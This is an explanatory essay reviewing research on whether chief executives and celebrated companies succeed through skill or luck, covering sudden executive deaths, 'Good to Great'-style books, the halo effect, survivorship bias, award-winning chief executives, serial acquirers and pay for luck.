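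The study shows that it matters who takes over, and a board knows before the appointment whether a candidate is a relative. The outsiders were also more likely to have run a company before and to have attended college, but the study does not show that they had better judgement. A son might do worse because he works shorter hours than an outsider or refuses to close the factory his father built. The study also cannot help a board choose between two outsiders.

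The usual explanation for the gap is that a family picks from a few relatives, while a firm that looks outside can pick from hundreds of candidates. Looking outside helps only if the people choosing can tell good candidates from bad ones, or if outsiders are better on average. The Danish data are consistent with both possibilities.

### Share prices after sudden deaths

When the chief executive of a listed company dies suddenly, the share price shows within days what investors expect. Suppose they valued the company at $500 million under the old chief, value it at $470 million under the likely successor, and expect the hurried handover to cost $5 million. The company's value should then fall by 7%, to $465 million. If they think the successor is just as good, it should fall by only the 1% that the handover costs, however important the job is. If they think the company would be worth $540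 million under the successor, it should rise by 7%.

*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) examined 53 cases. Share prices barely moved on average when the news came out, but the changes varied more than usual.

Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, studied 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives. They measured how far each company's share price moved, relative to what the market's movements would predict, on the day of the event and the next three trading days. The average move, whether up or down, was 3.0% in 1950–1969, 5.2% in 1970–1989 and 7.9% in 1990–2009. Prices rose in 42% of cases. Gilroy (2016), in *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs’ importance*, reports that the value of the sweet maker Tootsie Roll rose by 7%, or about $140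 million, when its chief executive, Melvin Gordon, died in January 2015.

The trend matches the growth in the CEO effect since 1950, but some of it probably has nothing to do with chief executives, because the figures include each share's ordinary ups and downs. The average move also grew when board chairs who were not chief executives died, from 2.4% in the first period to 4.3% in the last. If that increase reflects more volatile share prices in general, it would account for nearly two of the five percentage points by which reactions to chief executives' deaths grew.

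More importantly, the reactions measure what investors believe. If magazines had persuaded shareholders that chiefs were heroes, the reactions would have grown without any change in how much chiefs mattered.

### Whether investors were right

In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, latest version May 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth compared investors' reactions to chief executives' deaths with what happened next. They studied 449 American chief executives who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. They left out suicides, which a company's troubles might have caused. Over four days around the news of a sudden death, share prices fell by at least 13% at a tenth of the companies and rose by at least 11% at another tenth. That spread is about twice the usual one for these companies.

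Two years later, profits had changed little on average compared with those of similar companies, which agrees with Fee and his co-authors' research on deaths. But return on assets typically moved 1.3 points more, up or down, than at similar companies.

Investors partly foresaw which companies would do better. Profits tended to fall at the one-third of companies with the worst share price reactions and rise at the one-third with the best. Over three years, companies in the worst third went bankrupt, closed or lost their stock market listing 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while those in the best third did so 5.7 points less often. A gap that large between the two groups would arise by luck about 6% of the time.

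A difficult handover can explain falls in value but not rises, so the rises are the best evidence among the natural experiments that chiefs differ. They came mostly after the deaths of older chiefs. Share prices rose by 4.4% on average when the chief was over 65 and fell by 3.4% when the chief was under 59. For founders, the rise was 7.0% and the fall was 5.9%. Jenter and colleagues think that some older chiefs, especially founders and those long in the job, had become too powerful for their boards to remove. Lower pay for the successor explains little of the rises, because the median change in yearly pay was 0.01% of the company's value. However, the researchers had pay figures for only 48 cases.

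The findings also come closest to showing that outsiders can recognise a good chief before the later results are known. However, those investors had often watched the chief for years, which a board hiring a newcomer has not done. The chief's age, time in the job and other recorded facts explained less than 35% of the variation in share price reactions, so a checklist of such facts would not help a board much.

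Investors may also have been reacting to the loss of something other than the chief's judgement, such as a lender's trust. If a bank lends to a small company only because it trusts the founder, the share price will fall when the founder dies, and the company may later fail, even if the founder's decisions were no better than anyone else's. The smallest third of companies did suffer most, losing nearly 7% of their value on average.

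Jenter and colleagues also review evidence from other countries. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide (2022) found that Norwegian start-ups survived less often, grew less and earned less after their founders died. Julien Sauvagnat and Fabiano Schivardi (2024) found that executives' deaths harmed Italian firms only where few managers were available locally. This suggests that much of the harm comes from the difficulty of finding a competent replacement, even if the lost executive had no rare talent.

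### Where Jared Diamond thinks leaders matter

Jared Diamond, who wrote the history *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, reviews this kind of research in his 2026 book *Profits, Prophets, Coaches, and Kings* and concludes that leaders matter only under certain conditions. In an interview for *Genghis Khan got lucky with the weather. So did Mark Zuckerberg* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he attributes between 6% and 29% of the variation in companies' earnings to individual chief executives. He thinks they matter most in computers, perfume and cosmetics, films, toys and restaurants, where customers' tastes change quickly, and least in utilities, steel, shipbuilding and railways. He argues that the head of a regulated utility can decide very little and that 49 other people could do the job equally well. *Do CEOs actually matter?* (Diamond, 2026), an excerpt from the book, adds that chief executives have more influence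 in the United States than in Europe or Japan.

The ranking is a plausible guide to where a chief executive's choices can change results. It is a poorer guide to where chief executives are skilled, because luck can also inflate the measured CEO effect. A film studio's profits, for example, may swing with two or three lucky hits.

Diamond mentions a friend who became rich by designing T-shirts that teenagers would want two weeks later, and Diamond thinks he deserves every million. One designer's success is weak evidence of skill when he was chosen because he became rich. But he has to guess again every two weeks, so a list of all his designs and their sales could show whether he was skilled or lucky.

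Chief executives also seem to have little effect in English public hospitals. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, by Janke, Propper and Sadun, found little evidence that a hospital's work depended on who was in charge, even though the chiefs' pay differed as if employers thought some were better than others. The rules may leave these chiefs little to decide, or they may all be about equally good.

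Diamond raises the possibility that companies quickly weed out poor chief executives and that great ones are very rare. Most of those who remain would then be simply competent, and moving them between companies at random would change little. He makes a similar point about basketball coaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, which has spent over $150 million ending their contracts early. He says their losing records are what one would expect from chance. Skilled coaches could have such records if their opponents' coaches were equally skilled. But if each replacement was about as good as the coach before, the spending did little to improve the university's chances of winning.

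## Whether admired executives and companies stay ahead

If great chief executives are as rare as Diamond suspects, many of those praised as models in magazines and business books were probably lucky. Praise usually follows good results, so the fair test of an admired company is how it performs after the praise.

The best-known books on what outstanding companies have in common are *Good to Great*, which came out in 2001, and two older ones, *Built to Last* (1994) and *In Search of Excellence* (1982). Their authors did not first test whether luck could explain the companies' results.

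### How many years at the top rule out luck

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) provided that test in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* They took about 220,000 yearly results of American companies from 1966 to 2006 and sorted the companies into tenths each year by return on assets, after adjusting for industry, size and market share. They then counted how often companies moved between tenths from one year to the next. A company in the top tenth had a 49% chance of staying there the next year, while one near the middle had about a 3% chance of moving into the top tenth. *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio*, in Ivey Business Journal, explains an earlier version of their method for managers.

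The simulation in effect rolled a ten-sided die, loaded to match these frequencies, once for every year a company appeared in the data. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each of more than 17,000 companies to find how many years in the top tenth luck would produce. If ranks were random each year, a company in the top tenth would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of staying there for five more years. With the real frequencies, the chance is about 1 in 35, so long runs are much less surprising.

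In the 2009 version of the study, 856 companies had 11 years of data, and luck alone would have put 37 of them in the top tenth for five or more years. In fact 45 companies did this, so each had an 82% chance of being a false positive, according to *Business Success Is Mostly Luck And Not Managerial Excellence* (2009), a blog post that quotes the press release. The researchers therefore set a standard that companies would rarely meet by luck, and chose it so that few of the companies that met it would be lucky ones. A company with ten years of data had to be in the top tenth every year. A company with data for all 41 years had to be in the top tenth for 15 of them, and the drug company Merck was there for 22.

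The researchers could classify 150 of the 228 companies praised in eleven popular books. For 82 of these, luck had less than a 10% chance of producing the company's record, but only 30 also passed the stricter test for false positives. *What Really Works* did best, with six of 13 companies passing, and *Good to Great* had none of eight.

Failing the test does not show that a company was lucky. The loaded die is based on the histories of real companies, so it already reflects any skill that commonly helps companies stay at the top. Henderson and colleagues say only that nobody can confidently rule out luck for these companies. They also found more lasting top performers than the simulation produced, so something besides chance keeps some companies ahead, though it may be a patent or a dominant brand as easily as good management. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities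 from sustained superior performance*, argue that one must also account for how strongly early success contributes to later success.

Polson and Scott (2012), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, used much the same data with a different method. They compared companies in 93 countries with similar ones and tested the 37,014 that had at least five years of results. If each year's luck was independent, 1,076 had probably outperformed for reasons other than chance. To allow for luck that carries over, they shortened each record:

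effective years = actual years × (1 − c) / (1 + c),

where c is the correlation between one year's result and the next. With a correlation of 0.5, a 20-year record counts as fewer than seven years. This cut the number of companies to 262.

Nine popular books used 209 of the tested companies as examples, and only nine of those were among the 262. Some of the 209 appeared as warnings, so the other 200 were not necessarily all admired companies. Of the ten companies that differed most clearly from their peers, the books mentioned only Merck. The other nine included WD-40, which makes a lubricant, and a firm that handled bulk mail.

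### What happened after the books came out

Jim Collins chose the 11 companies in *Good to Great* mainly because their shares had returned at least three times as much as the market over 15 years, after a long period of ordinary returns. That requires beating the market by about 7.6% a year. If a company has no real advantage and its yearly return relative to the market has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, it has about a 5% chance of tripling the market's return over a given 15 years. Among 1,000 such companies, about 50 would do so by luck. The number rises if the researcher can choose when each company's 15 years begin.

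Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt (2008) followed the 11 companies in Jim Collins's *Good to Great* in later periods. Only one kept beating the market by Collins's own measure, and none did after an adjustment for risk, according to Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book*. Resnick and Smunt accused Collins of data mining in choosing the starting month. Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck (2008) also found that the companies' long-term share returns did not differ significantly from the average S&P 500 company's, according to the economist Peter Klein's *Good to Great: Neither Good nor Great* (2008).

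One of Klein's readers objected that the companies might have stopped following the practices Collins described. Klein replied that Collins had not tracked changes in leaders or practices either, so the later studies repeated his method for another period.

These results undermine Collins's claim that the companies' success would last, because he defined greatness by share returns. They are weaker evidence that the companies were badly run. Once investors recognise a company as excellent, they pay more for its shares, so its later returns should be ordinary even if its managers remain outstanding. Share prices do not affect return on assets, which Henderson and Polson used, in this way.

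In *What happened to the world's "greatest" companies?*, Chris Bradley, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, tracked the 50 companies in the three books for a longer period, 15 to 20 years after publication. A portfolio of them beat the market index by 1.7%, apparently per year, but a company's odds of beating the index were only 52 to 48. Eight companies beat it by more than 5%, and twice as many fell short by that much. Nearly all of the portfolio's lead came from Walmart, Intel and the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Removing the biggest winners afterwards would make almost any portfolio look worse, so the near-even odds are more informative.

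Chengwei Liu gives a much bleaker account of the same 50 companies. In The Conversation's *Huge success in business is largely based on luck*, he writes that 16 failed within five years of publication and 23 did worse than the S&P 500. "Failed" cannot mean they went out of business, because Bradley counted only three bankruptcies and six takeovers over the whole follow-up.

*A Great Company Can Be a Great Investment* looked at the companies that Fortune magazine listed each year from 1983 to 2004 as America's most admired. Their shares beat the market by a substantial and statistically significant margin. Unlike Collins's 11, these companies came from a list that Fortune published every year, so the researchers could not pick the winners afterwards.

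### Why success stories sound convincing

Phil Rosenzweig's *The Halo Effect* (2007) explains why the common features that such books find are suspect even if the companies are good. People who know that a company is doing well tend to describe everything about it favourably. In one of Rosenzweig's examples, journalists praised the network equipment maker Cisco for its attention to customers while its shares soared, then called it careless of customers after the shares collapsed. A researcher who relies on press articles and interviews will therefore find that successful companies listen to their customers, partly because people say this about companies they know are successful.

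Rosenzweig draws on a 1975 experiment by Barry Staw, who asked groups of students to predict a company's sales and earnings from its accounts. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well, and told others that they had done badly. Students in the supposedly successful groups remembered better communication and more team spirit. Unlike outcome bias, which distorts people's verdict on a decision, the halo effect distorts the evidence itself, so researchers cannot remove it by ignoring the results. They need descriptions written before the results were known, or facts that do not depend on opinion, such as spending on research.

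Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) argues that people learn mostly from companies that survived, which can make a risky practice look good when it does nothing for performance. The table illustrates this with three invented groups of 500 companies. Returns follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 points for cautious companies and 15 for bold ones, and a company closes if its return is below −5%.

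| | Cautious | Bold | Bold, and worse on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return of all 500 | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Companies that close | 11 | 126 | 160 |
| Average return of survivors | 5.3% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| Companies that return over 20% | 1 | 79 | 58 |

Anyone who looks only at survivors will think that boldness adds about six points to returns, when it adds nothing. Even if boldness lowers returns by three points, bold survivors still look better than cautious ones. Someone who studies only companies that return more than 20% will find that nearly all of them are bold. Researchers can avoid this error by listing the companies at the start and including those that don't survive in the results, as S&P does with funds.

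Companies promote managers whose gambles succeed and dismiss many whose gambles fail, so an ambitious manager who copies those at the top may take the same risks as people who never got there, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) article on Denrell's work.

### Chief executives who win prizes

Malmendier and Tate (2009), in *Superstar CEOs*, followed chief executives who had won awards from national media organisations. Their companies later had lower share returns and profits than before. Regression to the mean would explain some of that, so Malmendier and Tate compared the winners with chief executives who had not won but whose companies were similar in size, recent share returns and market value relative to book value.

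The non-winners' companies also fell behind afterwards, but much less than the winners' companies did, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*. Malmendier and Tate think winning makes chief executives worse at the job or less attentive to it. Winners joined more outside boards, wrote more books and received more pay. Their companies were also more likely to manage earnings, using accounting choices to make profits look better.

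The decline was greatest at companies with weak oversight of the chief executive, although chiefs there were no more likely to win prizes. A distracted chief would do more damage where nobody could object. Luck may also explain some of the decline, if journalists gave prizes to chiefs who had been luckier than those they were compared with in ways that the comparison missed, but fading luck would not obviously hit companies with weak oversight harder.

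A later study, *Award-winning CEOs and corporate innovation* (Pham, Veld and Veld-Merkoulova, 2018), suggests that the source of the award matters. Companies led by winners of media awards were no more or less innovative than similar companies. Those whose CEOs had won other awards produced 0.54% more patents the following year, a gain too small to help a board choose a CEO.

### Companies that keep buying well

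Some companies make dozens of acquisitions, so they have a longer record of large decisions than most chief executives ever do. Researchers usually score each deal by the buyer's announcement return, which is its share price reaction, measured as in the studies of sudden deaths.

Golubov, Yawson and Zhang (2015), in *Extraordinary acquirers*, found that the acquirer's identity explained as much of the variation in these returns as all the measured features of companies and deals combined. A company at the 75th percentile had an average return more than 6 percentage points higher than one at the 25th. Luck must account for some of that gap. If returns on single deals followed a bell curve and varied only by chance, with the same 6-point gap, averages over four deals would still have a 3-point gap. The returns also persisted from deal to deal, mainly among the best acquirers, which is better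 evidence of skill.

Researchers disagree about whether skill at acquisitions belongs to the chief executive or the company. Golubov and colleagues found that good returns continued after the chief executive changed, and that the characteristics of the management team did not explain them. They concluded that some organisations are extraordinary acquirers. Jaffe, Pedersen and Voetmann (2014) found persistence only when the same chief executive made successive deals. A rival that wants to make better acquisitions would gain much from hiring a successful acquirer's chief executive only if Jaffe and colleagues are right. Fewer pairs of deals presumably span a change of chief executive, which makes persistence harder to detect in them.

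Both studies assume that investors judge a deal correctly within days. In a 2020 working paper, revised in 2025, Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen argue that announcement returns have little relation to how acquisitions turn out. If so, investors may repeatedly welcome a company's deals because they admire the company, not because it chooses deals well. Similarly, a venture capital firm may succeed because of its reputation rather than its skill at picking investments.

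Investors may also see a deal coming. If they already think there is a 60% chance of a purchase worth $100 million to the buyer, the announcement will add only $40 million to the buyer's market value. *Revisiting acquirer returns* (Tunyi, 2020) found evidence that earlier studies had understated buyers' gains for this reason. The understatement is probably largest for the best-known serial acquirers, since investors expect them to buy again, so their skill may be greater than their announcement returns suggest.

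The newest work suggests that buyers with a special advantage now matter less. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* (2026) finds that the returns common to all acquirers rise over time, but the part specific to each buyer falls by just enough to offset the rise. The paper suggests that mergers now create more value, but that more of it would be available to other buyers too. Barney's argument implies that a buyer with no unusual advantage must expect rivals to bid up the price. On this reading, an extraordinary acquirer's record may partly reflect a good fit with its targets, which does not require judging them better than other bidders do.

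### Pay for luck

Boards could correct for luck when they set pay by comparing the chief executive with rivals who faced the same conditions. One reason to do so, from economic theory, is that paying chief executives for events they cannot influence makes their pay riskier without encouraging better work.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether boards do this. They estimated how much of a company's performance came from outside events, then measured how the chief executive's pay responded to that part. For oil companies they used the world oil price, which affects profits but which no single American chief executive controls. They also used exchange rates and the average results of each industry. Pay responded as much to gains from luck as to other gains. Companies with better oversight paid less for luck, which suggests that some chief executives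 had gained influence over their own pay.

In *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman repeated the oil test on 78 American companies over 24 years. A 10% rise in the oil price went with a 2% rise in executives' pay. At that rate, a doubling of the price would raise a $5 million pay package by about $740,000. Both chief executives and other executives benefited, and both bonuses and other kinds of pay rose. Pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down, and the effect was larger at companies with more insiders on the board.

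In a 2020 article, *No Asymmetry in Pay for Luck*, Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen dispute the claim that pay at companies in general follows good luck more than bad. If they are right, the case that chiefs are taking advantage of their boards would be weaker, but Bertrand and Mullainathan's main finding would still stand.

Pay for luck can also be rational. When oil prices rise, competitors expand and want experienced managers, so a company may have to raise pay to keep its own. The economist Paul Oyer made a general version of this argument in 2004. It would explain why executives below the chief executive, who have less power over the board, also earn more when oil prices rise. A high oil price also makes some decisions more valuable, such as where to drill, and a company might reasonably pay more for good ones. Share-based pay moves with the oil price automatically, and a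 board would need a more complicated contract to prevent this.

Removing all luck from executives' pay might also remove some of the reward for judgement. A chief executive who bought oil fields cheaply before the oil price rose may have foreseen the rise, but a contract that subtracts the effect of oil prices would pay nothing for that foresight. To tell whether the executive did foresee the rise, the board would need the price forecast the executive relied on when buying, and the executive's earlier forecasts to compare with it.
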